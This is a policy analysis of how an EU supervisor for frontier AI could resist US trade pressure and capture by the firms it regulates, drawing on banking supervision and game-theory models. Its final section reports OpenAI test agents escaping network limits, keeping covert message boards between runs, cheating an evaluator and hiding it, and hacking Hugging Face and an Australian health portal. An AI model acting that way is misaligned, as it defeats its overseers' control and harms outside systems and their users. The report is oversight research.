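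The Commission's decisions do not show whether political pressure has affected its enforcement of the DSA. By early December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings that companies had breached the act, but had fined only three of them, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. X, the only American company of the three, got the smallest fine, but three cases are too few to reveal a pattern, and the breaches were different. When accused of timidity, the Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines.

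Meta promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. A sensible regulator under no pressure might well have welcomed this settlement as much as a Commission afraid of Washington, because users get the improvement sooner.

Bruegel accepts that there is no proof so far of distorted enforcement, and that decisions not to open an investigation are hard to detect. Its clearest examples of the Commission giving way concern proposals for new rules. The Commission suspended work on a digital tax in 2021 after American threats, and in 2024 it dropped a plan that would have favoured European cloud providers in security certification. American pressure therefore has a better documented effect on EU lawmaking than on the Commission's enforcement.

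Pressure can also make enforcement too harsh. Some European politicians want the digital laws to reduce dependence on American technology, which could tempt the Commission to punish foreign companies unfairly. Bruegel found that official documents on digital policy used the phrase "protect European" about four times a year from 2000 to 2019, and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This increase is only weak evidence of protectionism, because the phrase can refer to protecting European children as easily as European companies.

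### A game of threats

Bruegel uses a simple game to argue that an independent agency would resist trade threats better than the Commission does. The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the United States decides whether to impose tariffs. Suppose that enforcement is worth 3 to the EU and costs the United States 2. Tariffs start a trade war, which costs the EU 5 and the United States 4. In the table, the EU's payoff comes first:

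| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | −2, −6 | 3, −2 |
| EU does not enforce | −5, −4 | 0, 0 |

*Without threats*, the EU enforces, because enforcing makes it 3 better off whatever the United States does. The United States does not impose tariffs, because they would make it 4 worse off whatever the EU does. The EU gets 3 and the United States gets −2.

*With a credible threat*, the EU believes that enforcement will lead to tariffs, even though they would also hurt the United States. The EU expects −2 if it enforces and 0 if it does not, so it does not enforce. The United States gets 0 instead of −2 and never has to impose the tariffs.

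*With delegated enforcement*, an independent agency applies the rules, and the Commission cannot stop it. Washington can still threaten tariffs, but imposing them would give it −6 instead of −2. It therefore leaves the agency alone, and the payoffs return to 3 and −2.

Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) calls this "burning the bridge", after a general who destroys his own line of retreat to convince the enemy that he will fight. It concedes that Washington might still impose tariffs, but expects Washington to get nothing in return.

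Delegating enforcement to a regulator does not always prevent threats. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, decides for itself when to investigate and fine companies, but the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation when Ofcom began investigating X in January 2026. Bruegel considers this threat empty because ministers could not have given Washington what it wanted. However, that is a prediction from the game-theoretic model, and a single threat is a weak test of it.

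#### When Washington commits itself

In the game, the United States reconsiders once it sees that the agency cannot yield. But a president who has promised tariffs in public may prefer to accept the losses they cause rather than back down. He may also accept a loss in Europe to frighten other countries that have similar rules, such as South Korea and Australia. If tariffs are certain, delegated enforcement gives the EU a payoff of −2, which is worse than giving in.

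Usually nobody can be certain whether enforcement will bring tariffs. If the chance of tariffs is *p*, enforcement gives the EU an average of 3 − 5*p*, which is better than giving in only if *p* is below 60%. Suppose *p* is 90% while the Commission is in charge. If delegation lowers it to 30%, the EU gains 1.5 on average, but if it falls only to 70%, the EU loses 0.5 on average and the Commission can no longer avoid the loss by choosing not to enforce.

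Delegation matters most when the evidence of danger is serious but still uncertain, because that is when foreign threats work best. Suppose a model might cause 30 units of harm, and a threatened trade war would cause 5. If the supervisor thinks the model has a 10% chance of causing that harm, the expected harm is only 3 units, so the threat is enough to stop the Commission from acting. If the chance is above one in six, the expected harm is more than 5 units, and the Commission should enforce the rules whatever Washington does. A supervisor of frontier AI would spend much of its time on uncertain cases.

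#### When lawmakers change their minds

The EU can also take back the powers it has delegated, so Washington would aim its threats at the lawmakers who control the agency's mandate. The EU's retreats over the digital tax and cloud certification suggest that such threats might work.

Changing the law need not take long. The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and they entered into force eight months later. If the payoffs in the game are yearly amounts, and eight months of tariffs would persuade the EU to abolish the agency's powers, the tariffs would cost the United States about 2.7. The end of enforcement would then save it 2 a year, so it would recover that cost in another 16 months. Retaliation could therefore be worthwhile against an agency that lawmakers can abolish, even though it looked pointless against a permanent one.

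The calculation wrongly assumes that Washington can be sure the EU will give in. Delegation also makes giving in more visible. The Commission can postpone a fine without telling anyone, but weakening an agency would require ministers and members of the European Parliament to vote on a public proposal. Companies that benefit from enforcement would have time to object, and a new US government might take office before the vote.

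A mandate is safer if it is hard to amend. The ECB's supervisory powers rest on a treaty clause that requires unanimity, so a single government can block an attempt to weaken them. A new digital agency would probably rest on Article 114 of the same treaty, the general clause for single-market laws, so a large enough majority of governments could amend its mandate with the Parliament's support. An AI supervisor with its own treaty could have the stronger protection. But a single government could then also block attempts to correct mistakes, which is a serious problem in a field that changes this quickly.

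### How much power an agency can have

The Meroni doctrine also limits what an agency can do. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let outside bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges and won. The court ruled in 1958 that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

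The court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. EU law had given ESMA the power to restrict short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) when it threatened financial stability. The court rejected Britain's argument that this gave the agency too much discretion, because the law set specific conditions for using the power and judges could review each decision. Bruegel adds that delegation is easier to justify where the task needs technical expertise.

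AMLA will go further still, selecting which high-risk institutions to supervise, giving them binding orders and fining them. It is a useful precedent, but lawmakers created it, and the courts may yet reject some of AMLA's powers. The court relied on Meroni again in June 2024, in a case about the sale of Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board had drawn up the plan for the bank, but the court held that the plan gained legal force only when the Commission endorsed it.

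Under this case law, an agency could probably request information, test models, inspect companies and monitor whether they obey orders. It could impose fines if the law defined the breaches and penalties precisely. The Commission would probably have to keep the more political choices, such as which models belong in the systemic-risk category.

Bruegel thinks the AI Act is less likely than the DMA to conflict with Meroni, because much of it resembles product safety law, where officials check whether a product meets set requirements. This is convincing for duties such as documenting a model, but less so for models with systemic risk, as Bruegel partly acknowledges, because someone has to judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough, and there is no agreed measure for that. An agency would therefore have a firm legal basis for gathering evidence about Larkfield's model, but a much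 weaker one for ordering Larkfield to delay the launch.

One solution would be to let the agency decide and give the Commission a few days to object in writing. Trade pressure could again influence cases, but less easily, because commissioners could no longer let a case lapse through inaction and would have to publish their reasons for stopping one.

### Proposals for a European agency

Three recent proposals would move digital enforcement out of the Commission:

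| Proposal | Laws the agency would enforce | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bruegel | The DSA only, for now | A full-time board like AMLA's |
| Zenner and Koomen | The AI Act, the DMA, the DSA and some cross-border data cases | A full-time board like AMLA's |
| de Streel and Meyers | Possibly every digital law the Commission now enforces | An EU agency, with the heads of national regulators taking part |

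Mariniello's position has become more cautious. In September 2025 he argued for delegating the Commission's digital enforcement in general. By March 2026 he recommended an agency only for the DSA, with 200 to 250 staff for 21 large platforms and search engines. He left out the AI Act because the law was still changing and because the officials who enforce it also help the Commission write better proposals, which would be harder from a separate agency.

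The first reason is weaker now that the amendments have taken effect in July 2026, though lawmakers may well need to change the Act again. The second is a real drawback, but an agency could lend staff to the Commission or publish advice on new laws. Bruegel also chose the DSA because it was under the most political pressure. But the dispute over Google in July concerned the DMA, which suggests that the target of political pressure can change quickly.

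Zenner and Koomen would create their agency by converting one that now manages EU spending on health and digital projects. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, and the two pay close attention to what politicians might accept. Converting an agency during negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget would look less like adding another EU body. The new agency would have 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission. Around 140 would deal with AI models and data at 10 to 14 companies, compared with just over 40 in the AI Office's safety unit.

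Their safeguards go beyond AMLA's in some respects. Nobody who held political office or a senior Commission post could become chair, and the other full-time board members would all have to come from different countries. Each stage of an investigation would have a deadline. If the agency missed one without good reason, its appeal board could set a binding date or send the matter to court. The rules on appointments and budgets do not prevent the agency from giving in to pressure by doing nothing, but deadlines make that harder.

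de Streel and Meyers (2025), in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*, take the Single Supervisory Mechanism as a possible model. A European Digital Agency would supervise companies that operate across the EU, while national regulators would handle complaints, check compliance and keep responsibility for smaller firms. They published the paper at CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among those supporting the project. This does not make the idea wrong, and large companies may simply want one predictable regulator.

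CERRE has considered the idea for several years. *Improving EU Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms* (Monti and de Streel, 2022) accepted the Commission as enforcer because a new body would take years to build, but de Streel preferred a separate authority in the long term. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) again lists a European system of digital regulators among its options. The bank model keeps local knowledge in the system, but it gives national authorities a say in each decision, so it protects the supervisor from a developer's home government less than a board like AMLA's does.

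The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to enforce the Act. The Commission will therefore judge whether it should lose some of its own powers. AMLA will need about four years from its founding to become fully operational. If the EU waited for the 2029 review and an AI agency took as long, the agency would not be ready before 2033.

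In the meantime, the Commission could at least separate the staff who enforce the law from those who write it or run industrial policy, as de Streel and Meyers suggest. This would not require new legislation. The Commission could also publish a timetable for each case and explain any delay. These steps would make interference easier to notice, but the same commissioners would still make the final decision.

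### Who would hold the supervisor to account

Insulating an AI supervisor from governments makes it less accountable to voters. It could delay a product that millions of people want, and voters could not remove the officials responsible. Zenner and Koomen admit that their design reduces this problem without solving it. They cite the legal scholar Marta Simoncini, who argues that the courts have approved a transfer of power to EU agencies that was never decided through a proper democratic process. The treaty clause behind AMLA was written for harmonising national laws, not for creating permanent supervisors.

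An agency can also be convenient for politicians. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues (2023), whom Bruegel cites, describe agencies as lightning rods that attract the blame for unpopular decisions. This is one reason a government might agree to create an AI supervisor, but voters would then find it harder to tell who is responsible for the policy.

The objection is strongest against an agency with a vague mandate. Elected politicians should decide which harms the supervisor must prevent and how much weight to give to innovation and free expression. They should also be able to judge its results and change its mandate by open vote. None of this requires a minister to decide whether Larkfield may launch its next model. The courts can cancel an unlawful order, and members of the European Parliament can question the chair in public, or in private when the evidence would help an attacker.

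These checks have limits. Courts are slow and mostly consider whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Few members of parliament could follow a dispute over how to test a frontier model, so they would need technical advisers independent of the supervisor and the developers. But the Commission is not fully accountable now either. If a commissioner quietly delays a fine after a call from a trade negotiator, voters never learn of the decision and cannot hold anyone accountable for it.

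Delegation also commits the EU to the agency's mistakes. Bruegel's game assumes enforcement is worth having. If the agency misjudges a harmless model and its order lowers the EU's payoff by 1, the Commission cannot stop that order either. Governments may also have good reasons to overrule a sound technical decision, for example during a war.

British law on monetary policy offers a possible model. In extreme economic circumstances, the government can direct the Bank of England on interest rates, but the order lapses unless Parliament approves it within 28 days. Member states could give themselves a similar power over an AI supervisor, allowing them to suspend its orders only by a large majority, with published reasons and for a limited time. Larkfield's home government or Washington could still ask for a delay to be lifted, but either would have to persuade most of the other governments in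 public, which is harder than putting pressure on one commissioner.

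## Capture by the companies under supervision

Larkfield could win over a supervisor's officials even if rules stop governments from instructing the supervisor. Capture seldom requires bribery, because an official who relies on a company for information, hopes to work there or thinks as its engineers do may favour it while sincerely trying to serve the public.

### How companies win over their supervisors

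In frontier AI, the biggest danger is probably that the regulator will depend on developers for its knowledge. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. It therefore recommends starting with broad principles, watching closely how companies apply them, and adding specific rules as regulators learn. This makes sense in a young field, but someone has to judge whether a model is "safe", and the most detailed arguments will come from the company. If a company's engineers call a test uninformative, an official who has never run one can hardly disagree. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people.

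Career prospects can influence officials without any explicit deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that close scrutiny can deter bribery, but an official can learn from past hiring alone that friendly regulators get good jobs. A bank examiner who annoys one bank can apply to many others, but there are only six or so frontier developers, so an official who annoys one loses the chance at a large share of the best jobs in the field.

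Companies in a small industry can also agree more easily on what to lobby for, though a rival may be glad to point out flaws in Larkfield's claims to the supervisor. A shared outlook is harder to notice than lobbying. AI safety specialists in companies and public institutes often trained together and read the same papers, so they may agree about which dangers matter even if no one has tried to persuade them.

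Funding is the easiest problem to fix. The average banking group pays less than 1% of the ECB's supervisory fees, whereas each of six developers might pay a sixth of an AI supervisor's budget. One company's departure would leave a gap in that budget, but lawmakers could fill it with public money more easily than they could replace the expertise.

### Is one supervisor easier to capture than several?

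Laffont and Martimort showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. Boyer and Ponce reached the same conclusion for banks in *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform* (2012), and Boyer explains their model in *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture* (2013).

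A bank has two kinds of risk, such as the risk to itself and the risk to the wider financial system. Each is low with probability *α*. The bank knows both risks, and supervision produces evidence of each low risk with probability *ε*. A public-spirited committee sets the rules and must leave even the riskiest bank enough profit to stay in business. A safe bank can therefore earn extra profit by passing for a risky one, and will pay to suppress evidence that it is safe. The committee decides whether to have one supervisor or two. A supervisor that finds evidence can ask the bank for a bribe to hide it. To keep supervisors honest, the committee must reward them for reporting evidence by at least as much as a bribe would be worth to them.

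Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank with two low risks gains 100 if all the evidence stays hidden and 50 if only one piece does. A bank with one low risk gains 40 by hiding the evidence of it. A single supervisor with both pieces of evidence can demand a bribe of 100. Two supervisors with one piece each do not know which kind of bank they are dealing with. A bank that gains only 40 will refuse a demand for 50, so the safe demand is 40 each, or 80 in total. If half the value of a bribe is lost in keeping it secret, the committee must pay 50 to keep one supervisor honest, or a total of 40 to keep two honest.

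The result depends on Laffont and Martimort's assumption that regulators make only offers that the company will accept whatever its type. A regulator willing to risk a refusal could ask for more. In Boyer's model, two supervisors are never worse than one, but the model leaves out the cost of running both, and Boyer accepts that a single supervisor may have better information. Separate units inside one institution might be a cheaper compromise.

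For AI, the model is a reason to divide supervisors by what they know rather than by country. One body could test Larkfield's models while another inspected its security and its internal use of AI. If three national regulators all read the same file, each would have all the information it needed to make a corrupt deal with the company.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Fraccaroli (2020) compared bank supervision in 116 countries between 1970 and 2016. Banks had fewer bad loans where a central bank and a separate agency shared supervision, but only in countries with a poor record on corruption. Elsewhere there was no significant difference. This is a correlation, and we may learn little from a general corruption score about officials who rely on a company's expertise. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, also warns that dividing supervision lets banks shop for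 a lenient supervisor, which a central body with common rules and data makes much harder.

#### When three regulators are better than one

Suppose a developer captures its home regulator with probability 0.4, and a central body, which is further from the company and has better staff, with probability 0.2. Now give three national regulators the power to act, each with a 0.4 chance of capture. If these chances are independent, the developer captures all three with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. The voting rule makes a large difference:

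| Who can order the developer to stop | Chance that capture prevents an order |
|---|---|
| The home regulator alone | 40% |
| A central body alone | 20% |
| Any one of three regulators | 6.4% |
| Any two of three regulators together | 35.2% |
| All three regulators together | 78.4% |

A central body is therefore worse than three active regulators, but better than one home regulator or a committee of the three that needs a majority. In practice, only A's regulator could stop Larkfield from using its model in A, so for that decision the risk is 40% again.

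The three regulators' chances of capture are unlikely to be independent. All three might rely on the same flawed safety test, hire from the same companies or listen to the same experts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared cause like these captures all three at once. For each regulator's total risk to stay at 40%, its chance of being captured when there is no shared cause must be 25%. The chance that all three are captured is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 21%, slightly higher than the central body's risk. If the chance of a shared cause were 10%, it would be about 13%.

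Three regulators with separate powers are also more likely than one to wrongly stop a harmless model. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

### Lobbying and enforcement against banks

*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of how lobbying affects bank supervisors. US regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement against banks that lobbied. If 2% of otherwise similar banks that did not lobby faced severe action, about 1.1% of lobbying banks would.

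The study covers formal actions against commercial and savings banks by the three federal agencies that supervise them. Banks that lobby differ from those that don't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. An earlier version, Lambert (2015), which uses data from 1999 to 2012, explains how the study deals with this. It controls for bank size and for measures of the six components of the CAMELS rating, and it compares lobbying banks with similar banks that did not lobby. It also uses the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices the bank had at the start, both of which should affect lobbying but not the bank's later conduct. The number of offices is less convincing, because a bank that starts large may get different treatment for other reasons.

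Lobbying could reduce enforcement without capture if banks used it to give the regulator accurate information that made an order unnecessary. Lobbying banks should then turn out to be sound. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a research summary published by the Cato Institute, Lambert reports that lobbying banks had a 12% higher risk of default and an almost 50% lower return on assets. He thinks this is more consistent with capture, but does not rule out that information also played a part.

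*Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2023) argues that lobbying can work by giving the regulator useful information. A regulator with limited time might promise to go easy on companies that can show their violations would do little harm, and concentrate on the rest. Without such a promise, it would seem to do better by investigating lobbying companies first, because companies with something to hide have the most reason to lobby. In data on 173 large US bank holding companies, lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions at well-governed companies and more at badly governed ones. Companies that lobbied also did better afterwards, and the well-governed ones accounted for the whole difference.

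The two studies disagree about how lobbying banks performed, and they cover different groups of banks. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel's results also depend on treating good governance as a sign that a bank can manage risk. Lambert's finding of less enforcement is fairly solid, but the reason for it is not well established. In merger control, Fidrmuc and colleagues (2018), cited by Bruegel, similarly found that US authorities were less likely to challenge a merger if the buyer had lobbied beforehand.

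For an AI supervisor, both explanations could be true of the same meeting. Larkfield might explain a real flaw in a test and also persuade officials to drop a test it would have failed.

### Staff who move between banks and supervisors

An official who hopes for a job at a bank might go easy on it, but might also want to impress it with their expertise. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tracked careers in US banking and its regulators. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency, they would probably hire fewer officials in strict periods. The pattern fits better with what the researchers call "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn complicated rules that banks later pay them to explain. Agarwal and colleagues' findings on state examiners also support this explanation.

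Banks may hire former officials for good reasons. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) found that financial companies became less risky in the quarter after such a hire, especially if the person came from an agency that supervises risk. They also found that the company's share price rose by an average of 0.6% on the day of the announcement. Investors may expect better risk management, better connections or both.

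There is stronger evidence that officials care about these jobs. US federal employees face limits on later private-sector work once their base salary passes a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll data on 22 million employees and found unusually many salaries just below that threshold, mostly in agencies with broad regulatory powers. This suggests that some officials gave up pay to remain free to take private-sector jobs.

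The effect on regulation looks small. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports an estimate that abolishing the limits would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. Frontier AI could be different, because the gap in pay is large and there are few employers.

### Influence over AI rules in Brussels

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers how they can show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office in several rounds, and companies could comment on each. Fortune reported in March 2025 on how the list of dangers had changed:

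| Draft | Disinformation and election interference | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First | Large-scale disinformation is a systemic risk | A systemic risk |
| Second | Large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values is a systemic risk | A systemic risk |
| Third | Risks to democratic processes are optional | Optional |

Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to Commissioner Virkkunen that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law in this way. They recovered part of what the third draft had removed. The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they identify a model's dangers, but it names only four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

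American developers had stepped up their lobbying before the third draft, but no public record ties this change to a request from a particular company. Brando Benifei, who led the protest, thought pressure from the Trump administration might have contributed. The experts may also have decided for themselves that developers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack more reliably than whether it harms democracy. If so, they may have shared the developers' outlook, or simply made a reasonable judgement.

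Zenner and Koomen report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about four times the cost of supervising six frontier developers at the ECB's rate per bank. The five largest US platforms together had more than one meeting a day with the Commission. These figures cover every digital law, so they show how much access the industry has but not what it obtained on AI.

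Zenner and Koomen also criticise regulators' reliance on outside experts with undisclosed ties to the companies under scrutiny, and mention that Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its data protection commissioners. In AI, people have moved between developers and public institutes in both directions. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British AI Security Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of favouritism. A public institute that hired no one from developers would exclude many of the people best able to notice a misleading test.

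### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI then made the same promise. This access could make a supervisor much less dependent on what companies choose to report. An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a training run may notice that a safety team's objection is missing from the final report.

The value of the evaluators' access depends on its terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions in the contract could grow until they cover the most important work. The evaluators' pay would also still depend on the company. Writing in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no developer that had said who outside the company could stop any of its activities.

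*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests multiplying each hour of testing by one weight for the evaluator's access and another for their independence. As an illustration, full access to the model's internals gets a weight of 1 and ordinary user access gets 0.2, while a fully independent evaluator gets 1 and one on the company's payroll gets 0.5. A thousand hours of testing then count as 500 if the company's evaluator has full access, 200 if an independent evaluator has ordinary user access, and 1,000 if an independent evaluator has full access. The weights are guesses, but they show why embedded evaluators are worth having even while the company pays them.

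Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating developers to pay into a common fund, which an independent body would manage. An evaluator with a concern would take it to a named executive, then to the company's board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. A person who does not report to the chief executive could halt three things:

- A training run above a set amount of computing power.
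- The release of a model above a set level of capability.
- The use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

A contract could establish all this without a new law. The New York clearing house set a precedent before the United States had a central bank by examining its member banks and expelling those that failed the examination. But those banks had a strong reason to police one another, because a panic at one could spread to the rest. A developer may gain customers when a rival has to delay a model, so it has less reason to keep a strict scheme going. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that the arrangement would eventually need a law.

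### Safeguards against capture

A *cooling-off period* temporarily bars officials from joining a company they have supervised. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' findings suggest that the rule should depend on an official's duties rather than salary, because people can keep their salaries below a threshold. De Chiara and Schwarz add that a ban may lead officials to demand higher pay and may keep useful knowledge out of companies. According to Drexel LeBow, tighter limits in the United States would reduce the supply of people willing to work for the government by only 0.14%. AI engineers might be harder to recruit because their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

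The supervisor could pay former staff during the ban. If five specialists on salaries of €150,000 left each year, paying all five for a year would cost €750,000, about 2% of a €36 million budget. Zenner and Koomen would also require outside advisers to declare their commercial ties in a register and to wait before advising on a former client.

Rotating officials between developers can loosen their ties to any one company, but it does little to stop them from wanting industry jobs or coming to share the industry's outlook when the developers have much the same culture and pay.

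Fees set by law prevent a company from cutting off funding to a supervisor that displeases it. Zenner and Koomen would build on the fee that large platforms pay under the Digital Services Act, 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Under such a formula, a developer that spends heavily and makes a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. A fee based on turnover or computing power would avoid this.

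*Published reasons* make it harder for a supervisor to hide a favour to a company. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers a regulator who identifies with the industry but has to hold a hearing, where watchdog groups can challenge the proposed decision. How well this works depends on how good the watchdogs are. Few outside groups could contest a judgement about a frontier model, and the supervisor would have to withhold evidence that might help an attacker. It could still publish every company submission that led it to change a test or a draft rule, with sensitive details removed. Such a record would have shown which companies asked for which changes to the Code of Practice.

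These measures do little once officials have honestly come to accept a company's mistaken view, but a *second body able to act* might help. If a developer captures the central supervisor with probability 0.2 and, independently, the second body with probability 0.4, it captures both with probability 0.08. The second body needs its own access to evidence, because otherwise it would inherit the supervisor's mistakes. It should also recruit differently from the supervisor, perhaps from aviation safety or hospital security as well as AI.

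The EU's Scientific Panel can warn the Commission about a model but cannot make the Commission test it. Lawmakers could let the panel order a test itself and pause the model's launch for a few weeks while the test takes place. A short pause would limit the damage if the panel was wrong.

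## Developers whose home state does not join

A European panel could pause the launch of a model in the EU, but most frontier developers would still train and use their models in the United States or China. The comparison with banking is weakest here. The ECB mostly supervises banks based in its own area, where it can reach the head office and the board. Subsidiaries of non-EU banks hold only 7% of the assets it supervises. A European AI supervisor would have the same reach over Mistral, but for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the leading Chinese developers it would be a host regulator, as B and C are for Larkfield.

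### The United States as home regulator

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal supervisor for frontier AI. It had a one-page accord, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the results. The accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not specify what the auditors must test.

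On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company chooses its own auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promises. That gives the accord some force, but not much over a company that promises little.

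The officials in charge are close to the president. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the vice-president and the Treasury secretary will serve on the new body under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but kept the rulebook private. A host regulator can hardly rely on the home state's rules if it cannot read them.

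The binding rules come from individual US states. California's law has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report certain incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a law for frontier developers. The maximum fine per violation is $1 million in California and $3 million in New York, and neither state can order a developer to stop a training run.

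The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. So far it has used an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Congress may go further with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would require incident reports and independent audits. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal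 use in an emergency.

No European supervisor has such a power over internal use. But the Secretary would first have to find "an imminent catastrophic risk", and the Secretary's department also promotes American exports. A flaw like Larkfield's might not qualify, because two-thirds of the expected harm would occur abroad.

Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also wants audits of AI systems that help build new models, and that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass.

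The US federal government can act quickly without a new law, as it did in June when it used export controls to force Anthropic's latest models offline. But export controls exist to protect American interests, and the government has no obligation to use them on behalf of hospitals in other countries.

### China and the dialogue with Washington

China closely controls AI services offered to its public, but its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. An unreleased Chinese model could therefore fall outside the main domestic rules as well as European ones. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which would promote cooperation between governments but would not inspect Chinese developers.

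Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what will count as an incident and who will staff each end of the channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a phone call would help only if the person answering could quickly find out what the agent had been doing.

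The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and the United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting.

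The dialogue may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two governments, but it offers other countries very little because neither government has promised to warn them about an incident or let them see how its developers work.

### Two incidents that crossed borders

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, add that OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

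From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Stan reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report says the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. During those four days, no government could have learned the cause by asking OpenAI.

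In the second case, The Straits Times reports, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The portal served Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its operator could check its own records for signs of a break-in, but only OpenAI's records could show what the agent had been trying to do and whether other agents were doing the same elsewhere.

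Four authorities had some claim to know about incidents like these, but in July their rights were very different:

| Authority | What OpenAI had to report | What the authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nothing under a federal AI law | Investigate under general laws or use export controls |
| California | Certain serious incidents, within 15 days | Seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
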